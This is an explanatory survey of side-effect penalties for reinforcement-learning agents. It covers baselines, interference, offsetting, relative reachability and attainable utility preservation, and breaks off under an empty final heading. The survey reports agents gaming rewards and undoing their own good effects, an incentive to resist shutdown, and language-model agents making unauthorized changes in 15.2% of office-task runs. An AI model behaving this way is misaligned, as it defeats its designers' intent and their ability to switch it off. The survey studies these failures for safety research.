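# How to measure an AI agent's deviation from a baseline when penalizing side effects

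## Side-effect penalties, baselines and the behavior they can cause

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. Most work on side effects concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A designer writes the reward, and it is much easier to specify what the agent should do than to list everything it should leave alone. An agent rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to spare a vase in its way, and one rewarded only for removing a computer virus has no reason to spare the user's other files.

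One general remedy is an impact penalty. The designer subtracts from the task reward a penalty that grows as the agent changes the world more. Computing the penalty requires a baseline, which is the state of the world to compare with, and a deviation measure, which is a function that turns the difference from the baseline into a number. The designer can choose the two separately, and they fail in different ways.

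### Weighing the vase against the omelette

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) starts from two tasks. In one, the agent must get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, the agent must make an omelette. Both agents will do something irreversible if left to themselves, but the first can avoid breaking the vase by taking a little longer, while the second can't make an omelette without breaking eggs.

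A flat ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase but also rule out the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. A penalty can protect the vase and still allow the omelette. Suppose the agent loses 1 point of reward by taking the detour around the vase, earns 50 by making the omelette, and receives a penalty of 5 for breaking either the vase or the eggs. It walks around the vase because losing 1 point is better than losing 5, and it breaks the eggs because it still gains 45 points overall.

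The formal version uses the standard model of reinforcement learning. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. At time step $t$ the agent sees the state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives the reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the world moves to the next state $s_{t+1}$, sometimes with an element of chance. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: the agent multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. One of the available actions, the no-op, has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. With an impact penalty, the agent receives at each step

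$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the deviation measure and $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task.

Choosing $\beta$ is also difficult. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) loosely interprets it as the designer's belief about how badly the reward might be wrong, and suggests starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) warns that the useful range can be very narrow. In that case, a designer who lowers $\beta$ in fixed steps may skip from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

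### Three states to compare with

Suppose an agent has been acting for ten steps, and the designer compares the present state with a baseline. The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent was switched on. The inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing for all ten steps. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had acted as it did for nine steps and then done nothing on the tenth.

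Turner and colleagues point out that each choice of baseline rests on an assumption about where the good in the world comes from. A designer who picks the starting-state baseline assumes that the world was already well arranged when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline fits a world where processes already under way, such as other people's work, will arrange things well if left undisturbed. The stepwise inaction baseline fits a world where those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, as people adjust to a robot in the room.

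"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Armstrong and Levinstein, who proposed the comparison with inaction in 2017, meant that nobody ever turns the agent on. Later experiments mostly have the agent take the no-op at every step. This is easier to simulate but slightly different, because a machine's presence alone can change what people around it do. Outside a simulator, there is also no ready-made no-op. Victoria Krakovna, first author of the 2018 paper, called this a possible obstacle to realistic use on the podcast AXRP in 2021.

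### Interference

The starting-state baseline is the obvious choice, and it works well as long as only the agent changes the environment. To test what happens otherwise, Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld, a toy environment made of a few squares, that represents a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt advances one square after each of the agent's actions, carrying a dish of sushi towards a hungry person who will eat it when it arrives. The agent has the unrelated task of reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt on the way.

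An agent with no penalty has no reason to take the sushi, but under a penalty with the starting-state baseline, it can lower its penalty by taking the food away before the person eats it. Once the person has eaten, the world differs irreversibly from its starting state, and the baseline penalizes the agent for that difference even though the agent did not cause it. Stopping events the agent did not cause in order to lower the penalty is called interference. The same penalty would also penalize an agent for the movement of a clock's hands.

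The inaction baseline removes the agent's incentive to stop the person from eating the sushi. The person would have eaten it if the agent had done nothing, so the eaten dish does not count as a deviation.

For a while this story was all there was by way of a definition. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, supplied a formal one. Set the task reward to zero everywhere, so that the agent receives only the side-effect term. Let $\pi'$ be the default policy, for example doing nothing, and let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the discounted total of the side-effect term that an agent collects from the start by following a policy $\pi$. There is an interference incentive if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ does better than the default:

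$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

An agent with no task should have no reason to act, so any reason it does have must come from the side-effect penalty.

The paper's smallest example has two states. By default the world passes from the first to the second and can never return, but the agent can block the passage and stay in the first. If the agent gets a bonus for keeping possible future goals within reach, with no baseline, it will block the passage, because staying in the first state keeps both states reachable. To prevent this, the designer would have to weight the second state far more heavily than the first, at least a hundred times as heavily with a discount factor of 0.99.

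Krakovna and colleagues then prove that their own side-effect term, with an inaction baseline built in, creates no such incentive in any deterministic environment. The proof does not hold when the environment includes chance events. Suppose a person walks into the room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone in that one case and keep the vase whole in the other nine. An average over all ten futures is the wrong baseline for every one of them. The designer wants to compare the agent's effects with the particular future that was going to happen. In a simulator, the designer can get that future by fixing the random seed, the number that determines all the chance events, but the 2020 paper offers no way to get it outside a simulator.

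### Offsetting, and why the stepwise baseline needs rollouts

The inaction baseline has a different flaw, which appears when the task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase replaces the sushi on the conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. In the baseline, where the agent does nothing, the vase breaks. Once the agent rescues the vase, the real world differs from the baseline, and the agent is penalized at every step while the vase stays whole. The agent therefore does best by taking the vase off, collecting the reward, and putting it back on the belt to break. Undoing one's own effects to return to the baseline is called offsetting. Agents did this in the 2018 experiments, provided that the deviation measure penalized taking the vase off the belt in the first place.

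Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to deal with this case. After the rescue, it compares the agent's next action with idling next to a vase that is already safe, so idling incurs no penalty. The agent incurs the penalty for the rescue only once, at the same step at which it earns the reward, so smashing the vase later would not reduce its penalty.

A baseline that restarts at every step misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent drops a vase from a high building. One step later, the vase is still falling and intact. When it hits the ground, the agent isn't penalized for breaking it, because the vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that last step.

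To catch delayed effects, the designer can use inaction rollouts, which simulate what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The designer compares two rollouts, one from the state after the agent's action and one from the baseline state. If the agent drops a vase, the vase breaks in the first rollout but stays in the agent's hand in the second, so the agent is penalized at the moment it drops the vase. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, which is simple but misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, giving less weight to distant steps.

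Rollouts need a model that can predict what the world does when the agent idles. The simulated agent takes one action and then does nothing. Lindner and colleagues observe that such an agent can jump but cannot plan its landing, so an action that is harmless as part of a sequence may look disastrous. They would prefer the simulation to continue with the actions the agent actually intends to take.

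### The open door

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues published a counterexample to the stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts, which had seemed for about a year to solve the problem because it produced neither interference nor offsetting. In the example, an agent has to go to the store. It must open the front door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, wind will blow in and knock over a vase. The agent should therefore shut the door behind it.

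Under the stepwise penalty, when the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts that wind will come through and break the vase. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase immediately, whether or not it later closes the door. One step later, the agent is outside, and the default is now that the door stays open and the vase breaks. Walking away therefore adds no penalty, while closing the door departs from the default and may be penalized. The inaction baseline instead uses a house where nobody opened the door and the vase is whole, so the agent has a reason to go back and close the door.

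Shutting the door is offsetting, as is smashing the rescued vase. But the open door was only a means of getting to the store, whereas the intact vase was the goal of the task. The inaction baseline can give the agent an incentive for both kinds of undoing, while the stepwise inaction baseline gives it no incentive for either.

### Which baseline to prefer

Krakovna changed her mind about this. The 2020 paper recommends running the default policy from the start of the episode and using the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. If the agent earns reward in every state where the vase is whole, rather than once for lifting it, it no longer benefits from smashing the vase. She argues that the reward should cover what the agent should do, including keeping the rescued vase whole, and the penalty should cover what it should not do. The reward in the belt example was badly written anyway.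 Krakovna recalled on AXRP that in the first version, the agent put the vase on and off the belt to game the reward.

Lindner and colleagues reject the fix for three reasons. A reward large enough to keep the agent in the finished state may also be large enough to make it ignore the harm that state causes. Many tasks have no finished state and instead give reward gradually. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task has an incentive to resist shutdown. The last objection seems the most serious, because the fix could prevent a minor harm, such as a broken vase, by making the agent harder to turn off. Lindner and colleagues suggest instead drawing a causal graph of the task and forbidding the agent to undo the effects of reaching the goal, but they have a version only for tasks with a definite goal.

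Another way to separate good undoing from bad is by how long ago the agent acted. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, would allow offsetting over a short window and discourage it over a long one. For example, a robot should close a door it opened a minute ago, but reversing something it did years ago is more dangerous because people will have made plans around the change.

If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes within seconds. The stepwise inaction baseline therefore compares every action with a crash. As the 2018 paper noted, an agent that spills coffee on the seats gets no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it too. Starting the comparison at the beginning of the trip helps if the car was parked then, but not if the agent took over from a human driver at full speed. Following the road would be a better default than doing nothing, but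 that is a driving policy, and someone would have to write a new default for every kind of task.

The underlying disagreement is about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe course of action, and by that standard the car example rules out inaction as a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues say in 2020 that it only has to represent what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent isn't penalized for events it did not cause. On that view, a bad default isn't a flaw in itself, but the car example is still a problem because the agent isn't penalized for spilling the coffee.

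The choice of baseline remains unsettled. Krakovna said in 2021 that she had no good answer. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise inaction baseline, for the original reasons that it penalizes each action only once and does not penalize inaction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which concerns agents that accept correction, also uses a no-op as its baseline, defined as an action that leaves the state unchanged. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) returns to the world in which nobody deploys the agent and uses that world's value as the line between benefit and harm.

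Recent tests of language-model agents can measure side effects without a counterfactual. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives such agents 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checks every change they make against a list of changes the user authorized. Across eleven models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorized change. A change stays on the record even if the agent undoes it, so offsetting gains the agent nothing. However, somebody has to write the list for each task, and impact penalties were meant to avoid that work.

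### What the baseline leaves open

Besides a baseline, a side-effect penalty needs a measure of how far apart two states are. By a literal count of physical differences, they are always far apart, because, as Naiff and Goel note, any action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, each of which goes on to disturb others. A robot that crosses a field changes next month's weather. Nobody minds an ordinary change, but people would mind a hurricane a great deal, even though both differ from what would have happened had the robot stood still.

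The designer of a deviation measure has to decide how much more to penalize breaking a hundred vases than breaking one, whether to penalize changes the agent could easily reverse, and whether to penalize improvements as well as losses. Most proposals are attempts to answer these questions without considering what people value. Krakovna told AXRP that a measure that leaves out human preferences entirely probably can't be useful.

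## Measuring the distance between states and the loss of reachable states

One way to avoid counting atoms is to describe each state by a limited number of features. A feature is a number that summarizes one aspect of the state, such as the temperature of a room or how many of its vases are whole. If $\Phi(s)$ is the list of all the features of state $s$, the deviation measure can be the distance between two such lists:

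$$d(s_t;\, s'_t) = \lVert \Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s'_t) \rVert$$

The designer can add up the differences, take only the largest, or use straight-line distance. All three take little computation because the agent only has to subtract one list from another, which is probably why state distance is still used. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents in skills that each change chosen parts of the state, and penalizes straight-line distance from the starting state over all the other parts. It scales each variable by its range, so that a variable running from 0 to 100 doesn't outweigh one running from 0 to 1.

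### Billions of features

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had far more powerful systems in mind. They wanted millions or billions of coarse, unrelated features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hoped that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. The AI would estimate its own effect on the features, so nobody would have to measure them. The designers would have to leave out any feature tied directly to the AI's operation, such as its electricity consumption.

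Their penalty compares probabilities. Let $X$ be the event that someone turns the AI on, and let $V$ be one complete set of values for all the features. The penalty is the largest change in probability that turning on the AI makes to any such set:

$$R = \max_V \, \lvert P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X) \rvert$$

The measure uses probabilities so that chance consequences don't count as high impact. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by one vote. Armstrong and Levinstein want this to count as low impact, because many small things could have changed the result and the AI could not have predicted that breakfast would.

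But taking the maximum seems a weak choice. Suppose the future without the AI is spread evenly over a million sets of values, and the future with the AI is spread evenly over a different million. The AI has completely changed the distribution, but $R$ is only one in a million. Adding up the differences over every $V$ would detect the change. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the maximum.

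### Where distances go wrong

How well a distance between states works depends on which features describe the states. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a spinning fan, which is constantly changing if the state records the angle of its blades but not if it records only that the fan is on. Purely physical features do worse. *Worrying about the Vase* mentions total particle displacement as one possible definition of state distance. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument against such measures. An AI may work out that its actions slightly unbalance the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison.

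In a chaotic environment, small disturbances grow, so every action leads to a state far from the baseline and receives a large penalty. Lindner and colleagues expect an agent in such an environment to do nothing. If the designer lowers the penalty enough for the agent to act, they expect it to cause real damage that the penalty can't distinguish from ordinary chaotic changes. They add that this matters most when common actions, like moving, have unpredictable effects. If only firing a weapon does, a penalty that discourages firing barely interferes with the agent's work.

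Better prediction makes the problem worse, because an agent with a better physics engine can foresee more of the differences it will cause. Coarse features help only partly, because the weather affects them too. Lindner and colleagues therefore favor comparing probabilities, averaged over every disturbance the agent did not cause, but in 2021 they knew of no implementation.

Distance also doesn't reflect whether a change can be undone. Krakovna (2018) points out in *AI Safety* that a distance is symmetric, so the agent receives the same penalty for breaking a vase that would have survived as for saving one that would have broken, although breaking the vase is clearly worse.

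Finally, a small change can be more harmful than a large one. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to production. It can choose among several reactions that yield the same product but different waste. The designer adds a penalty for the mass of waste released, compared with a baseline in which the plant stands idle. The AI then picks a reaction with high output and little waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction would release a larger mass of harmless oxygen. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because a high weight makes the AI shut the plant down and a lower one leaves the risk of toxic waste. The same penalty would discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free.

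A designer could repair this case by weighting each chemical by its toxicity, but would then be listing harms one at a time.

### Penalizing only the final distance

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, keep state distance but change when the agent pays for it. The ordinary penalty applies at every step the agent spends away from the baseline. Their distance-impact penalty applies to the change in distance. Writing $d_t$ for the distance from the baseline at time $t$, the penalty for the step from $t$ to $t+1$ is

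$$\gamma\, d_{t+1} - d_t$$

An agent that moves away from the baseline gets a penalty, and one that moves back gets a refund. To find the total over an episode of $T$ steps, discount each penalty and add them up:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left(\gamma\, d_{t+1} - d_t\right) = (\gamma d_1 - d_0) + (\gamma^2 d_2 - \gamma d_1) + \dots + (\gamma^T d_T - \gamma^{T-1} d_{T-1})$$

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, leaving $\gamma^T d_T - d_0$. The agent and the baseline start in the same state, so $d_0 = 0$ and the total is $\gamma^T d_T$. Griffin and colleagues prove that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact.

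This has mixed consequences for offsetting. If the agent that opened the door on its way to the store closes it before the wind does any damage, that cancels the whole penalty for opening it, as the designer wants. But under the inaction baseline, the agent that rescued the vase from the conveyor belt ends with a penalty unless it puts the vase back to break. It still has an incentive to smash the vase, although it no longer gains by doing so early.

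The agent also receives no penalty for temporary harm, such as blocking a fire exit all afternoon and clearing it before the episode ends. Switching to the stepwise inaction baseline would make this problem worse, because the final distance would then compare only the agent's last action with doing nothing. An agent that did nothing on its last step would receive no penalty for anything it had done before.

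The factor $\gamma^T$ also shrinks the penalty as episodes get longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, the final distance counts for about 37% of its value after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500, so the designer would need a much larger weight on the penalty in long episodes.

Griffin and colleagues found that distance-impact penalties could prevent side effects in a range of gridworlds while still letting the agent finish its task. The method also works with agents that learn by trial and error without a model of their environment. However, it has every weakness of the distance it uses. For example, it cannot distinguish a broken vase from a moved one unless the features distinguish them.

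### Unreachability

To separate a moved vase from a broken one, a designer can ask how hard it would be for the agent to get back. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;\, y) = \max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;\, y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x; y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under the policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for reachability. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, reachability is the agent's highest probability of ever reaching $y$ from $x$, regardless of the number of steps.

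The unreachability measure is one minus the reachability of the baseline state from the current state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t;\, s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t;\, s'_t)$$

Without discounting, the agent now receives no penalty for moving a vase as long as it could put everything back, but it receives the full penalty of 1 for breaking the vase. It also receives no penalty for saving a vase that would otherwise have broken, since it could still break it.

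However, 1 is also the maximum penalty. In the Box gridworld, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal, and the agent can push the box but not pull it. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can still push it back. But doing so leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. Both routes therefore have an unreachability of 1, and the agent takes the shorter one. This happened with every baseline in the 2018 experiments.

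Magnitude insensitivity means giving the same penalty for a small irreversible change as for a large one. Krakovna describes the result as a "what the hell effect", in which the agent has no reason to avoid further irreversible actions once the task has required one. For example, a cooking agent that has broken an egg would receive no additional penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

### Relative reachability

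Relative reachability replaces the single baseline state with every state there is. For each state $s$, the designer asks how much harder it is to reach from where the agent is than it would have been from the baseline, and then averages the losses over the set $\mathcal{S}$ of all states:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s} \ell(s), \qquad \ell(s) = \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t;\, s) - R(s_t;\, s)\big)$$

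Here $\ell(s)$ is the loss for state $s$. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses count. In the Box gridworld, once the box is in the corner, the agent can't reach any state where the box is elsewhere. Pushing the box to the right keeps many of those states reachable, so the longer route has a smaller penalty and the agent takes it.

Relative reachability compares states one by one, so gaining access to one state can't make up for losing access to another. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases and four possible states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Suppose the second vase would have broken anyway, but the agent breaks the first and leaves the second whole. Two states are reachable in either case, so a measure that only counted options would show no difference. Relative reachability is 1/4, because the agent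 can no longer reach the state in which only the second vase is broken. Penalizing a drop in empowerment, a measure of how reliably an agent can reach many different states, has the same problem as counting options. An agent that destroyed one thing and supplied another might keep its empowerment unchanged.

### Breaking $k$ vases out of $n$

To see how the three measures grow, suppose a larger room holds $n$ vases that the agent can break but never mend. The baseline is the room with every vase whole, and the example leaves out the agent's position and any discounting.

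Each vase is either whole or broken, so there are $2^n$ states, all reachable from the baseline. Once the agent has broken $k$ vases, only the other $n-k$ can still vary, which leaves $2^{n-k}$ states. The fraction lost is

$$d_{RR} = \frac{2^n - 2^{n-k}}{2^n} = 1 - 2^{-k}$$

If the agent breaks $k$ vases, the feature distance is $k$ when the designer uses one feature per vase and adds up the differences. Unreachability is already 1 after the agent breaks one vase.

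| Vases broken | Feature distance | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Increase in relative reachability from the last vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The relative reachability penalty rises with every vase the agent breaks, as Krakovna and colleagues intended, but each broken vase adds only half as much as the one before. The total number of vases doesn't affect the penalty, so breaking one vase adds 0.5 whether the room has one vase or a hundred.

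This brings back a milder form of the "what the hell effect". In a task that combines the omelette and the vase from the earlier examples, the omelette is still worth 50 points and the detour still loses 1 point. Each egg counts the same as a vase, and the penalty is applied once, at the end, multiplied by the weight $\beta$. If the recipe takes three eggs, the vase would be the fourth thing to break, and breaking it would add $\beta/16$ to the penalty. The agent cooks the omelette and spares the vase for any $\beta$ between 16 and about 57.

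With five eggs, no weight $\beta$ both protects the vase and leaves the omelette worth making. Breaking the vase adds only $\beta/64$ to the penalty, so protecting it takes a weight above 64, but above about 52 the penalty for the eggs exceeds the 50 points the omelette earns. Feature distance would work with any weight between 1 and 10, but it would also penalize the agent for every cupboard it left open.

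Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. That could restore the importance of the vase, but it would require asking people what they value. The researchers also note that reachability accounts for time but not for other resources, so a state one step away counts as close even if getting there would use a lot of them.

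### The cost of checking every pair of states

To compute relative reachability exactly, the agent needs the reachability of every state from every other. If each vase is either intact or broken, ten vases give 1,024 states and about a million pairs, and twenty give about a million states and a trillion pairs. Including the agent's position increases these numbers further.

In the 2018 experiments, the agent built its table as it explored. It began by assuming that no state could be reached from any other, and shortened the known paths each time it saw a new transition. This works in a gridworld without chance events. Krakovna and colleagues said the exact measure was not tractable in more complex environments, and suggested using a set of representative states.

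In a large environment, an agent may also never return to exactly the same state. The 2018 paper therefore offers a version that gives partial credit for reaching similar states, equal to $e^{-\delta}$ for a state at distance $\delta$ from the target. But the designer has to define this distance, which again means deciding which features matter.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues arrived at nearly the same measure in 2020 from a different starting point. Side effects matter, they argued, because people may want the agent to do something else in the same environment later. An agent that has broken a vase can't put flowers in it. They therefore give the agent a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks, where each task $i$ is to reach one particular goal state:

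$$\text{bonus} = \beta D \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i}\right]$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, which the paper sets equal for all states. $N_i$ is the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal from its current state. The expectation is the value of the task, and it is higher for goals that take fewer steps to reach. $D$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise. A reward for being able to return to the starting state is the special case where returning there is the only possible future task.

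The two-state example showed that this bonus causes interference when it has no baseline. To fix this, the paper adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. Both agents then head for the goal, and the real agent gets its bonus only when both have arrived. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent needs $n'$, the value of the task becomes $\gamma^{\max(n, n')}$, so the real agent gains nothing from being able to arrive first.

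In a deterministic environment, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability. The smaller of two powers of $\gamma$ is the one with the larger exponent, so the value of the task equals $\min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$. The loss that relative reachability records for the same goal is

$$\max(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n,\, 0) = \gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$$

The agent can't affect $\gamma^{n'}$, which depends only on the reference agent, so maximizing the bonus is the same as minimizing the loss.

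The equivalence fails when outcomes are random. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that each agent independently has a 50% chance of reaching some goal. Relative reachability shows no loss because the chances are equal, but the probability that both agents reach the goal is only 25%. If the real agent made its own arrival certain, that probability would rise to 50%, so the bonus gives it a reason to improve on the default, while relative reachability does not.

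Krakovna and colleagues tested the bonus in five gridworlds. They counted interferences per episode in Sushi, the conveyor-belt restaurant, and side effects in the other four. The side effects were breaking a vase, pushing a box into a corner, and trapping boxes while collecting coins. The two coin environments are based on the puzzle game Sokoban, one with two boxes and the other with three. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so those tasks can't be done reversibly.

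| Bonus | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
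| Future tasks, with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The agent with a bonus for returning to the start behaved well only where it could finish the task reversibly or had no side effect to avoid. In the coin environments, it lost the bonus when it collected the first coin, and then it trapped every box. The exact future-task bonus with a baseline prevented all the unwanted behavior, but the program ran out of memory with three boxes.

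The approximate version uses a small neural network, trained on goals sampled from 100 stored states, to estimate how easily the agent can get from one state to another. It ran in every environment, but the agent still trapped about a quarter of the boxes when there were two and about a third when there were three.

Later theory supports the idea behind the bonus. Turner et al. (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, consider an agent that will learn its true objective only later. They show that its best policy trades off its current reward against its ability to do a range of future tasks.

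## Measuring the change in which goals the agent could achieve

Reachability treats every goal as a state to reach, but many goals are of other kinds. A factory owner may want the floor clean all day, or as many widgets as possible by evening. Reward functions can express all of these goals, so Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures impact by how well the agent could still do under a variety of reward functions. An attainable utility is the highest value the agent could obtain from its current situation if it pursued a given reward function.

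### How the penalty works

The designer first chooses a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which serve only to measure impact. In the first experiments, each function gave every state its own random number between 0 and 1.

For each auxiliary reward function, the agent learns $Q_i(s, a)$, the most it could obtain under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then did its best for $R_i$. It learns these values by trial and error while it learns the task. It then compares each action with the no-op, written $\varnothing$, and adds up the differences:

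$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \rvert$$

This sum would double if the designer doubled all the auxiliary rewards, which would mean nothing. The agent therefore divides it by the total value available when it does nothing:

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s, \varnothing)$$

The weight $\lambda$ does the job that $\beta$ does in the general formula for an impact penalty, so the agent's reward becomes

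$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s, a) = R(s, a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s, a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 to an agent that does nothing now. An action that breaks something changes these values to 10, 2 and 5. The penalty is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, the scale is 10 + 6 + 4 = 20, and the ratio is 0.25. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the default in the gridworld experiments, the action lowers the agent's reward by about 0.17, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

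Reaching the goal also ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. All the values $Q_i(s, a)$ drop to zero, so the penalty equals the scale and their ratio is 1. The agent therefore receives $1 - \lambda$ for finishing. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent loses points by finishing, so it never does. This limit on $\lambda$ is the same for every random set of auxiliary rewards, because the scale cancels out, but it does depend on the task reward. If the goal were worth 50 points, the limit would be 50.

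If the discount factor is low, the auxiliary values depend mostly on what is close to the agent, so even walking changes them a lot and incurs a large penalty. But if it is very close to 1, the agent needs far more experience to learn the values. In the Box gridworld, where the agent can wedge a box into a corner, Turner and colleagues got the best results with a discount factor of about 0.996.

### One formula for reachability and attainable utility

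Krakovna and colleagues point out that AUP and relative reachability are both value-difference measures, with the general form

$$d_{VD}(s_t;\, s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

Here $x$ ranges over the sources of value, $V_x(s)$ is the value of state $s$ according to $x$, $w_x$ is a weight, and the summary function $f$ determines how a difference in value counts. In relative reachability, each source of value is the reachability of one state, every weight is $1/|\mathcal{S}|$, and $f$ counts only losses. In their version of AUP, each source is an auxiliary reward function, every weight is one divided by the number of these functions, and $f$ counts gains and losses equally. The designer can choose $f$ separately from the rest.

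The designer can get relative reachability from attainable utilities by using one reward function per state, which gives 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. This works only if the agent can receive the reward only once per episode. A state $N$ steps away then has a value of $\gamma^N$, which is its reachability. If the agent could stay there and receive 1 at every step, the value would be $\gamma^N / (1 - \gamma)$, which is a hundred times as large with a discount factor of 0.99. States where the agent can stay would then count for far more than states it can only pass through. Turner and colleagues avoid this in their comparison by capping the values at 1.

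### Which vases count depends on the auxiliary rewards

In the room of $n$ vases, the designer could use one auxiliary reward function per vase, which gives reward as long as that vase is whole. If each function has value $v$ at the start, breaking $k$ vases reduces $k$ of those values to zero. The penalty is $kv$, the scale is $nv$, and the ratio is $k/n$.

The penalty for breaking the tenth vase is now the same as for the first. This solves the five-egg omelette problem, for which relative reachability had no suitable weight. With five eggs and one vase, the penalty for each breakage is a sixth of the weight, so the agent cooks the omelette and leaves the vase intact at any weight between 6 and 58. But the designer had to list the eggs and the vase.

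Random rewards need no list, but they behave quite differently. Suppose each auxiliary reward function gives each of the $2^n$ states a random number between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is so close to 1 that only the best reachable state matters. The largest of $m$ such numbers is $m/(m+1)$ on average. Breaking $k$ vases reduces $m$ from $2^n$ to $2^{n-k}$, so the average loss per goal is

$$\frac{1}{2^{n-k}+1} - \frac{1}{2^n+1}$$

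For ten vases, this gives:

| Vases broken | Relative reachability | One reward per vase | Random reward per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.5 | 0.029 |
| 9 | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.499 |

When the first vase breaks, about half of the random goals have their highest-reward state become unreachable. But 512 states are still reachable, and the best of those gives almost as much reward. The change measured with random rewards is therefore very small for the first vase and largest for the last, which is the reverse of relative reachability. This effect is much weaker in a gridworld with a few dozen states, and discounting probably weakens it further by giving nearby states more weight.

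### Why random goals might protect the right one

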